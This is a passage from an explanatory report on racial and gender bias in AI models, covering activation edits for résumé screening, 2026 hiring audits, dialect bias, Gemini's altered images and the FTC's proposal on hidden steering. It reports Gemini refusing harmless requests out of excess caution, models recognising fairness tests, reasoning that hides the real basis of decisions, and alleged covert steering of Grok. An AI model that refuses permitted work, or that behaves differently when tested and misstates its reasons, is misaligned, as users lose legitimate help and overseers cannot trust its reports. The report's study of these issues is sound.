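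A more serious side effect is a change in overall acceptance rates. Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates in the Meta setting. Afterwards it accepted about 67% of both, an increase that an employer would miss if it checked only the gap between groups. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias. That explanation fits Mistral, where the rate for Black candidates fell from 46% to 33%, about the level for white candidates. It does not fit Gemma-3 12B, because removing a preference for one group should not raise acceptance rates for both. The midpoint along the race direction is apparently not a neutral point for hiring, at least in this model.

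### Whether the edit changes a disposition

The edit does not change the weights, so the gap returns if someone switches the edit off. In this respect the edit is a correction, though it acts before the model reaches a decision.

The edit inside the model also works in situations its designers did not use to build it, as one would expect of a change in disposition. Karvonen and Marks found the directions in short synthetic scenarios and applied them to real résumés, several companies and a highly selective job. An earlier attempt by other researchers was less successful, cutting bias by only about half in two smaller models and carrying over poorly to new prompt formats.

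Whether the edit counts as part of the model depends partly on how the developer releases it. The edit consists of multiplications and additions with fixed numbers, much like the network's own layers, so a developer could build it in permanently and release the result as a new model. The new model would make exactly the same decisions as the old one with the edit switched on. Building the edit in would prevent anyone from removing it by forgetting a setting, but would do nothing more to address the cause of the gap.

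The bias comes from a tendency to favour some applicants once the model has picked up their race or sex. The edit removes that information without changing the tendency. If race affects the decision by a route the edit misses, the preference will probably reappear. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), which develops a related method, warns that erasing too little of a concept "can give a false sense of protection". It also notes that race or sex can be entangled with information the task needs, so a more thorough edit might also remove some of that information. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and white candidates and only men and women, so their results don't cover age, disability or other ethnic groups.

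Retraining might change the tendency itself, but the researchers did not compare their edit with fine-tuning. *Race and gender bias as an example*, by one of the researchers, notes that the models already treated people equally in the simple scenarios, so training on those would have had nothing to correct. To get examples of the bias to train on, developers would first have had to discover that a careers page could bring it out. The researchers needed only examples that differed in race or sex to build their edit.

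### Hiding the name instead

The edit works by withholding information, as does the much older precaution of removing names from applications. Any employer can remove names, even one that rents a commercial model and has no access to its activations, and anyone can check a redacted résumé by reading it.

But other details in a résumé can also suggest an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line saying that the applicant belonged to the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or one with mostly white students (Georgetown or Emory). When the prompt included details about Meta, Mistral Small and Gemma-3 12B each favoured the applicants from the historically Black colleges by an average of about 7.6 points.

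A college can also signal prestige or a particular education, so race might not explain the whole gap. However, the researchers built the edit from scenarios that did not involve these colleges, and it still reduced the gap to about 1 point in Mistral and 2 in Gemma-3 12B, both now in favour of the other colleges. This is good evidence that the models were responding largely to race.

Languages, hobbies and volunteer work can reveal ethnicity too, as *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found with anonymised résumés in Singapore. An employer could delete these details, but some might be relevant to the job. The internal edit can leave a college or language on the résumé and still reduce its effect as a sign of race. For an employer that runs an open model, the edit is probably the better of the two corrections, provided the employer also checks its effect on the overall acceptance rate.

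### Audits in 2026

The preference for Black and female candidates reverses an older pattern. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except for a typically Black or typically white name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points, slightly more than the 1.6 points that a field experiment had found among large American employers. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap.

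The most likely explanation is that developers trained their models against the older bias and overshot. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) supports this by comparing 20 instruction-trained models with 9 that had only been pre-trained. The instruction-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical white candidates, but they selected disabled candidates 6% less often. If this explanation is right, changing the models' weights gave some groups an advantage similar to the bonus points that Congress banned in 1991, though no one chose how large it would be.

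Some contributors to the LessWrong discussion suggested instead that a model imitates the hiring it expects from a company like Meta. This could explain why a company's name matters, but it less easily explains why asking for only the top 10% of candidates also widens the gap. The direction of the bias also varies between settings. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive wording in a job advertisement raised most models' scores for non-white candidates relative to white ones, while wording about cultural fit led a Mistral model to score non-white candidates 1.27 points lower.

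A model's written reasoning is still an unreliable guide to its biases. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reused the résumés from the 2025 study with seven models that reasoned before deciding. Five models favoured women and five favoured Black-sounding names, by about 3 to 5 points, but the models seldom gave gender or race as a reason. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, but it still favoured Black-sounding names.

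The most recent of these audits, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage, and found almost no bias. Shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant, and none of the 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference. The newer models may well be fairer, but the audit used minimal prompts. The 2025 models had also passed tests with minimal prompts before anyone added a company's details, so the result does not establish how the newer models would behave with Meta's careers page in the prompt.

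The models also usually identified the test when asked about it. Vohra and Ravikiran showed them four copies of one application under different names and later asked what the request had been for. The models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They ranked all such copies equal, but they did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a racial preference. In a disguised version with applications of varying quality, only 2% of their answers mentioned a fairness test, and there was still no detectable racial gap in hiring.

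An audit can also make a model look biased when it isn't. *Beyond the Name* (2026) made nine open models choose between pairs of résumés and found that one group's selection rate appeared to be only 0.39 times the other's, far below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. The gap came from the test's format and the order of the résumés. A developer who adjusted the model to close the gap would have introduced a real bias.

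None of these name tests could settle a case like the one against Workday, whose screening software many large employers use. As Gao and colleagues report, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the company must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. Software that ignored names could still reject these applicants more often because of career gaps, the colleges they attended or the year they graduated.

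## Racial bias that remains after safety training

Safety training changes a model's weights, but it can have much the same effect as correcting outputs after the fact if it improves only the answers to questions the trainers thought of. Researchers check for this by comparing the results of explicit and implicit tests of bias. In an explicit test, they ask the model about a named group, for example whether it agrees that women are bad at managing people. In an implicit test, they give the model some other task, such as pairing words or judging the writer of a message, and check whether the results differ between groups. The résumé experiments were implicit tests that used decisions. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) also describes tests of word association and of the text a model writes.

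### Removing gender from word embeddings

An early warning came from word embeddings, a simpler technology. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, which an algorithm computes from the words that appear near that word in a large body of text. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors, so the vectors reflect stereotypes as well as meanings. One embedding trained on Google News completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

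Researchers measured this bias by subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he", which gives a gender direction. A word's position along it shows how male or female the word is. To remove the bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) edited a finished embedding, setting this position to zero for every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother". Zhao and colleagues (2018) instead trained a new embedding that concentrated information about gender in the last number of each vector, so that a user could delete that number. Both methods greatly reduced the measured bias without harming performance on standard tasks. Karvonen and Marks later made an edit similar to Bolukbasi's to the activations of résumé-screening models.

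Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether the gender information was really gone. They took the 500 words that had originally leaned most towards each sex and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters by similarity alone. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words that had originally leaned towards one sex or the other, then used it to predict which way 4,000 others had leaned. Random guessing would be right half the time.

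| Embedding | Clusters match gender, before fix | After fix | Classifier correct, before fix | After fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited after training | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Trained to isolate gender | 100% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Both fixes had changed how close words were to "he" and "she" but had barely changed how close those words were to each other. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the methods were mostly "hiding the bias, not removing it". They agreed in principle with fixing the problem during training, but the classifier detected more bias in the embedding that Zhao and colleagues had trained this way than in the edited one.

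Some of what they recovered is ordinary meaning. Nurses and caregivers do similar work, so an embedding that placed the two words far apart would be worse. The experiments also included no decisions about people. Gonen and Goldberg warned that a résumé classifier could use the remaining cues to favour men, but they did not build one, so they showed only an opportunity for discrimination.

### The same message in two dialects

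Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested whether dialect affects the decisions AI models make about people. They adapted the matched-guise technique from linguistics, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They mainly used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

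The researchers put each version into a prompt that never mentioned race, such as "a person who says [the tweet] tends to be", and recorded the probability the model gave various adjectives as the next word. If "lazy" is consistently more probable after the African American English version, the model associates the dialect with laziness. A second set of tests used 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect, because people who write in different dialects often also write about different things. The two sets gave similar results.

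The researchers tested 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The adjectives they used to measure the models' associations with African American English came from studies, beginning in 1933, in which Americans chose the words they thought typical of various ethnic groups. The models' associations with the dialect were more negative than the stereotypes about African Americans in any of those studies. When asked about African Americans by name, most of the models gave much more favourable answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two trained on human feedback, linked African Americans only with positive qualities such as "brilliant" and the dialect only with negative ones such as "lazy".

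African American English also affected the models' decisions. The models linked the dialect with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and were least likely to link it with psychologist, professor and economist. Jobs more strongly linked to the dialect tended to have less prestige, though the link accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in prestige. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt added that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

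The models had to decide each case from a single tweet, which no court would do, and most of them were old even in 2024. But the effect went in the same direction in every model tested on convictions, and in all but T5 for death sentences. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with errors, and found that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not fully explain the results.

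To see what feedback training had changed, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which had not received it. The table shows how favourable each model's strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans by name | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement in the first row is large, while the change in the second could easily be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues say the training hides racism on the surface but leaves it in place at a deeper level. Another reading is that the model had two separate tendencies, one towards a named group and one towards a dialect, and that training really changed the first. This reading fits their own explanation that common datasets for feedback training contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

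Part of the training signal may work against African American English. During feedback training, developers often replace human raters with a reward model, which predicts human ratings. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models tend to prefer other text to African American English and judge the dialect less accurately. A developer who tests only for prejudice against named groups can miss bias against a dialect and will overestimate how much the training achieved.

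### Tests of newer models

The pattern persists in more recent models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered yes-or-no questions about people based on short texts. One experiment varied only the name, and the other varied only the dialect.

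All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3 percentage points. But all 19 rated writers of African American English as less hireable than writers of the same text in standard English, by an average of 31 points. The models were also 77 points less likely to call the dialect version professional. That figure is hard to interpret, because a model might be correctly describing how most offices would see the text. This explanation is less convincing for intelligence, since 16 of the 19 models rated the dialect's writers as less intelligent.

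Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to audit. Swapping the names on an application is an obvious test, but far fewer people think to change the dialect. This would explain why the name test shows an overcorrection while the dialect test shows a large gap in the other direction. This is still a hypothesis because Törnberg did not compare the models before and after training, and the hireability result for dialect comes from only 15 pairs of texts.

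The dialect gap may reflect a dialect's prestige as well as its speakers' race. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested how ten open models described possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. All ten linked African American English with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Nigerian Pidgin generally fared even worse. But the models favoured Nigerian Standard English, which educated Nigerians use in formal settings, over standard American English when judging tenants, though not when judging neighbours or roommates. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them, so the result for Nigerian Standard English is less secure than the one for African American English.

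An obvious fix is to train a model to treat the two dialects alike. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They first had Llama and two other models rate tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap between dialects was generally larger when a model rated both versions of a tweet together than when it rated them separately, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3.

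The researchers then trained Llama to give each tweet in African American English the same score it had given the standard version when rating the tweets separately. In separate ratings, this narrowed the gap for about half of the 12 traits. In side-by-side ratings, it narrowed the gap for four traits and widened it for eight, though most of these changes were smaller. The training changed how the model scored single tweets but did little to make it treat the dialects equally.

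### Models that pass explicit tests

Researchers can also use word association to look for bias that a model's stated views don't show. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 standard tests of explicit bias, and it did very well. For example, when a question did not contain enough information to choose between people from different groups, GPT-4 said so 98% of the time.

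They then borrowed from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into categories. A language model has no meaningful reaction time, so the researchers asked it to choose one of two names or groups for each word on a list. For example, it might have to write "Julia" or "Ben" after words about home and work. The score is

bias = (share of Julia's words that are about home) + (share of Ben's words that are about work) − 1

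The score is 1 if Julia gets every home word and Ben gets every work word, 0 if each gets an equal mixture, and −1 if the stereotype is completely reversed. For example, if there are eight words of each kind, and Julia gets six home words and two work words while Ben gets the rest, the score is .75 + .75 − 1, or .5.

The researchers tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found bias on 19 of them. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". They also had models write short profiles of two people and decide which of two roles, such as executive and secretary, each should get. GPT-4 more often recommended the Black candidate for the secretary's job and the white candidate for the executive's. The decisions were less biased than the word associations, but on average the models still disadvantaged the stereotyped group more than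 half the time.

### Reading "black" as a colour

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) investigated how training could produce such a split by comparing two versions of Llama 3 70B, one only pre-trained and one also safety-trained. The explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver". The implicit prompts asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

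| Test | Before safety training | After safety training | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit: pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Safety training had apparently reduced one kind of bias and increased the other. Some of the increase may instead reflect better instruction-following. Models that have only been pre-trained often follow instructions poorly, and haphazard answers would pull both figures from before safety training towards 50%. Even so, a rate of 91.4% after training is far from neutral.

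The researchers suspected that the trained model was processing "black" and "white" as colours. To check, they used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They gave the smaller Llama 3 8B a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. They replaced the hidden word's activations with those that "black" or "white" had produced in the word-association task. They measured how much this raised the probability of the answer "color" and subtracted the change for "race". A positive score means that the inserted activations shifted the answer towards colour.

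| Words in the association task | 8B score before training | 8B score after training | Stereotyped pairings by the trained 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" alone | −.02 | .19 | 91.4% |
| "Black" and "white", labelled as colours | −.02 | .19 | 93.6% |
| Names such as DeShawn and Jake | −.04 | −.35 | 38.5% |

After training, the 8B model treated the ambiguous words almost exactly as it treated words labelled as colours, but it recognised race clearly when the prompt used names. Sun and colleagues propose that recognising race activates the model's learned caution about stereotypes, so the caution stays inactive when the prompt is ambiguous.

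They tested this by making the 8B model more aware of race. First they inserted the activations produced by "Race: black and white" into the model as it processed the word-association prompts. This reduced stereotyped pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%, and it worked best in the early layers. They then fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous question about black and white received an answer about race. Stereotyped pairings fell to 42.4%, slightly past the neutral point. Agreement with explicit stereotypes also fell, from 61.1% to 11.5% when they trained only the early layers. Training all the layers reduced it to 0.5%, but the model then failed to properly answer 16.8% of questions in another bias test, up from 0.7%.

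These experiments are good evidence that how the model reads the two words affects its answers, but weaker evidence for the rest of the explanation. The fine-tuning examples often discussed discrimination, so the model might have learned to be careful about that subject as well as to read the words as races. The 8B model also agreed with 61.1% of explicit stereotypes before the repair, so it didn't show the contrast between good explicit answers and bad implicit ones that the researchers wanted to explain.

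Sun and colleagues' repair is nearly the reverse of the one Karvonen and Marks applied to résumé screening. Karvonen and Marks removed information about race because the models were using it to choose between applicants, whereas Sun and colleagues added it because the model seemed not to account for race where it might be relevant. Both repairs could be right for their own cases. Abdullah and Orji describe a 2026 study by Himelstein and colleagues that found biased preferences in the hidden layers of ten models, although training had suppressed those preferences in the models' answers. Adding information about race to such a model might not help, because the information is already there.

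### Whether word associations predict harmful decisions

The results for names in the last row of the table raise a serious doubt about *Aligned but Blind*. If training had strengthened a prejudice against Black people, the model should pair names such as DeShawn with guilt and weapons, but it did so less than half the time. The 91.4% may mostly reflect what English speakers associate with the colour black. Sun and colleagues reply that they judge bias from the reader's perspective, so an association counts if someone could plausibly take it as racial. That standard gives developers a fair reason to avoid such answers, since they may hurt a reader whatever their cause. But it does not show that the model would treat a Black applicant or defendant worse.

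Bai and colleagues tested directly whether GPT-4's word associations were linked to its decisions by having it complete a word-association task and a related decision in the same prompt. A one-point increase in the association score, the distance from neutral to fully stereotyped, multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. That would raise a 50% chance of such a decision to about 73%.

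The design probably exaggerates the link. A language model reads its earlier answers before giving the next one, so a model that has just given "management" to Ben may choose Ben to run the management workshop just to be consistent. The researchers acknowledge that the decisions closely mirrored the word lists. Their results for all eight models also include some mismatches between the two tests. Only the decision test found bias against Asian and Hispanic names, and only the association test found bias for Buddhism and body weight.

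The résumé audits are a harder test because their tasks were closer to real use. Most of the newer models either favoured Black names or showed no clear preference. A developer who knew only that models link "black" with unpleasant words would have wrongly expected them to reject Black applicants.

Jessica Hullman made a broader objection to an earlier version of the study by Bai and colleagues. In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024), she argues that researchers will always be able to construct prompts that reveal some bias. A model learns vast numbers of associations from its training text, and later training changes its responses to only certain kinds of input. Developers would not want to remove every association with sex or race, because some are harmless and others are historical facts. Hullman therefore recommends asking how likely a task is to come up in practice,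 and how the model compares with the people who would otherwise do it.

Bai and colleagues reasonably answer that nobody can list every decision a model might make, so word associations can show developers where to look first. They also found that GPT-4 was less biased when it considered one person at a time than when it compared two, and employers often need to compare applicants. A word-association test can serve as a quick screen, with a bad result being a reason to test real decisions, but those tests are still necessary after a good result, as the Asian and Hispanic names show.

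Hullman's question is less of a problem for the dialect studies. Most people write résumés in standard English, so dialect may seldom matter there, but it could matter a great deal when software reads people's everyday writing. Hofmann and colleagues mention hiring systems that analyse applicants' social media posts, and Abdullah and Orji mention tools that screen messages from prospective tenants. Testing with different names would not detect the problem in either case, and removing the applicant's name would not fix it.

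## Gemini's altered images and the US proposal on undisclosed steering

Bias in an image generator is easier to notice than bias against a dialect, which can go undetected until someone designs a test for it. Anyone can ask for twenty pictures of a judge and see which groups are missing. Image generators learn from captioned pictures, mostly taken from the web, and tend to show the kind of person most often pictured with a given word. For Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023), Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass used one such model, Stable Diffusion, to generate thousands of pictures of people in various jobs. About 3% of the judges in the pictures were women, compared with 34% of judges in the United States.

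OpenAI had noticed a similar tendency in its own generator, DALL·E 2, which showed mostly white people and Western settings unless the user asked for something else. In July 2022 the company announced a correction. When a user asked for a person without giving a race or sex, as in "a firefighter", the system would now show people who reflected the diversity of the world's population. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

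OpenAI said it applied the technique at the system level, and users soon worked out how. When they asked for a person holding a sign without saying what was on it, the sign sometimes read "black" or "female". The software was apparently adding such words to their requests. If so, the model's underlying tendencies were unchanged, and it was responding to a different prompt from the one the user had typed.

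### What went wrong in Gemini

Google gave its chatbot Gemini the ability to draw people in early February 2024, and included a correction with the same aim. Within three weeks users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that Gemini seemed not to show white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024). Google suspended Gemini's ability to draw people on 22 February.

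The next day Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Gemini drew its pictures with a separate model called Imagen 2. Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexual images and pictures of real people. It had also tuned it to show a range of people, because Gemini has users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably does not want only one ethnicity. But a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that.

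Raghavan named two faults. The tuning did not account for requests that clearly should not produce a range of people. The model had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

The first fault makes sense if the correction worked like OpenAI's. A request for a German soldier in 1943 gives no race, so a rule that checks only for words such as "Black" or "white" will treat it like a request for a dog walker. To apply the correction properly, the software would have to take the historical setting into account. The second fault seems more like a side effect of training. But Raghavan did not say whether Google had retrained Imagen 2, changed the requests that Gemini sent to it, or both, so outsiders could not tell whether the underlying model still had its original skew.

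Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned. In August 2024, Google began to restore the ability to generate pictures of people, starting with paying users and using a newer model, Imagen 3. Google said it had improved its evaluations and adversarial testing, but did not explain what determined who appeared in the new version's pictures.

### From government purchasing to consumer protection

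The pictures came up again in Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. Its opening section criticizes an AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order barred federal agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", a phrase quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026).

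The order applied only to what the government buys. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) point out in a joint comment to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that the order also said the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private marketplace. Vendors could comply by disclosing their system prompt, meaning the model's standing instructions.

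Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". It named Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as one that might force models to give false results. The FTC enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Both of its commissioners voted to seek comments on a proposed statement, which the FTC (2026) announced on 1 July.

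The Federal Register lists the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal. The comment period closed on 31 July, and the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version. Public Knowledge and its co-signers note that even a final statement could not impose legal duties by itself. The FTC would use it to tell companies what kind of conduct it might sue over.

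### The FTC's reasoning

The argument has five steps.

1. AI companies have told the public, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems try to give the best output that technology and resources allow. The FTC cites advertising that calls Anthropic's Claude "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion".
2. Users therefore reasonably expect a system to pursue what they asked for. They may want it to balance accuracy against brevity or clarity, and someone who asks for a tall tale does not want accuracy at all. But they do not expect a hidden ideological aim.
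3. A company that deliberately steers outputs towards such an aim is likely to deceive its users. Under the FTC's usual test, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions.
4. The company can avoid deception by disclosing the aim. A line in the terms of service will not do, and the further the aim departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be.
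5. A company cannot excuse deception by saying that it was trying to comply with a state law. If a state law requires deception, federal law overrides it.

The FTC's main example is a company that secretly trains a model to correct what the developer regards as "historical injustices" in its answers to factual questions. The agency excludes hallucinations, which are false statements caused by technical limits, although a company could still deceive people about how often they occur. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the FTC shows how much users depend on AI answers by citing a Forbes column's figure that over 90% of them do no further fact-checking.

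Gemini's pictures would have been a difficult case under the proposal because Google deliberately steered them towards variety but did not intend the false depictions of Black soldiers in the German army. The FTC's exclusion for technical errors probably would not have protected Google, since the errors came from a design choice. But the agency would still have had to show that users did not expect any steering.

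### Colorado's law

Colorado's original act, passed in 2024, gave AI companies a duty to guard against discriminatory results. The FTC describes this as a broad duty to avoid outputs that might lead to disparate impact. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, who works for an association of privacy specialists, replies in *A view from DC* that the duty applied only where an AI system was a substantial factor in an important decision, such as one about a job, home or loan.

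The act never took effect in that form. In April 2026 xAI sued to block it, the Justice Department joined the suit, and a federal court barred the state from enforcing it while the case continued. In May the legislature replaced the act with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers of software that materially influences such decisions to supply documentation, and companies that use the software to notify the people affected. According to PPC Land, the maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation.

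The FTC wrote that the new version "poses many of the same concerns", because a developer can still be liable for discrimination that results from a customer's use of its product. It expects that a developer would sacrifice accuracy for "so-called 'equity'" to avoid liability, and then hide having done so.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its co-signers say this misdescribes the law. The liability section divides fault between developer and customer in suits under existing discrimination law, and a developer is liable only for uses it intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. The sections they describe do not require developers to change outputs. The law also excludes systems not meant for the decisions it covers, so it probably would not have applied to a chatbot's pictures of Vikings.

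The FTC's prediction about incentives is still plausible. In 1981, the US Employment Service adjusted test scores by race, although no statute required it. It did so partly because employers feared discrimination suits, and it gave applicants a misleading account of the results. Colorado's law could put similar pressure on a software company.

But the FTC's claim that federal law overrides Colorado's depends on Colorado requiring companies to deceive people about their outputs, not just pressuring them to adjust those outputs. Courts usually find such a conflict when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. Under the FTC's own fourth step, a company could obey both by adjusting its outputs to reduce discrimination and telling its users prominently. Arnold & Porter suggest that the FTC might argue obstruction instead, on the grounds that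 Colorado pushes developers into changes too complicated to disclose fully. That claim is weaker, and no court has tested it.

The FTC may also lack the power to settle the matter through a policy statement. The joint comment cites the Federal Communications Commission's attempt to enforce an internet policy statement against the cable company Comcast. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010, holding that policy statements do not give an agency regulatory authority. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) adds that Congress considered blocking state AI laws in 2025 but did not.

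### Whether an unaltered output is a true one

Stable Diffusion's images of judges badly misrepresented the American judiciary, although nobody had steered them towards diversity. They are a clear counterexample to the December order, which refers to laws that alter "truthful outputs" as if a model's answers were true until somebody interfered with them.

Whether steering makes a picture more or less accurate depends on what the user asked for.

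| Request | What accuracy depends on | Effect of steering towards variety |
|---|---|---|
| A German soldier in 1943 | The historical record | Makes the picture less accurate |
| Twenty American judges | Who the country's judges are | Can make the set more accurate, or overshoot |
| Someone walking a dog | Only that there is a person with a dog | None |

If a developer raised the share of women in pictures of judges from 3% to 34%, the pictures would match reality. If it raised the share to 50%, they would be off by 16 percentage points, still less than the original 31. OpenAI's target was the world's population, which is about half women. Pictures of firefighters that met this target would show about as many women as men, although most firefighters are men.

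Zweifel-Keegan asks whether the FTC would call a model accurate for faithfully reproducing its training data, even if the data are skewed, or for giving answers that match the world. The joint comment goes further and argues that there is no unaltered model to use as a baseline. A model fresh from pre-training is barely usable, and people choose which answers they prefer at every later stage. A program that detects tumours in scans can be accurate, because doctors can check whether a tumour was there. A chatbot's individual statements can be accurate too, but the groups say it is incoherent to call its overall behaviour accurate. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) also argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means.

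This objection is stronger against the executive order than against most of the FTC's proposal. The FTC compares an output with what the user wanted, which doesn't have to be what an untouched model would produce. A company that steered its judges towards the true proportions could say it was giving users the accuracy they expected. People can also tell that a chatbot is inaccurate on a particular point, as Gemini was about the German army, without measuring its overall accuracy.

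The FTC's case is weaker on Colorado, where it assumes that reducing discrimination makes AI systems less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes this, citing more than a decade of research on AI systems. The FTC's own 2023 action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also casts doubt on the assumption. The agency said Rite Aid's facial recognition system especially harmed Black, Asian, Latino and women customers, and, as EPIC recounts, it faulted the company for failing to test whether the system's matches were accurate. The bias and the inaccuracy were largely the same fault, so a more accurate system would also have been less biased.

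Evidence from hiring is mixed on whether correcting for bias reduces accuracy. Ranking job seekers within their own racial group made the General Aptitude Test Battery slightly worse at predicting performance. But when Karvonen and Marks edited language models to stop them preferring one of two identical résumés, the edit does not seem to have suppressed anything true. A regulator would therefore have to measure the effect of each correction. Companies may act before that happens. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) advises lenders and their suppliers to consider whether their existing bias tests and output adjustments could count as suppressing accuracy. A lender that responded by dropping the tests would know less about its model's errors.

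### Who would judge

The FTC concedes in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw". Many critics think this difficulty is reason enough to keep a federal agency from drawing that line. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that officials would have to decide what counts as the best possible output or an ideological distortion. It compares the proposal with a warning the FTC sent Apple News in February 2026 about its choice of stories.

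Public Knowledge and its co-signers compare the policy to an agency announcing that newspapers have promised to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or carry a permanent disclaimer. They argue that this would plainly violate the First Amendment, and that AI developers' choices about what a model should say deserve similar protection. Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to answer that it is policing misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. That answer is stronger when a company has made a specific false claim about its product than when the FTC infers the claim from slogans.

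The groups also doubt that the FTC would apply its theory evenly. Grok has at times brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions and given implausible praise to Elon Musk, xAI's owner. The groups attribute such episodes to steering by Musk or the company, and write that the FTC has never acted on them. If they are right about the cause, Grok fits the FTC's description of hidden steering better than Gemini does, because Google was at least trying to serve users in many countries.

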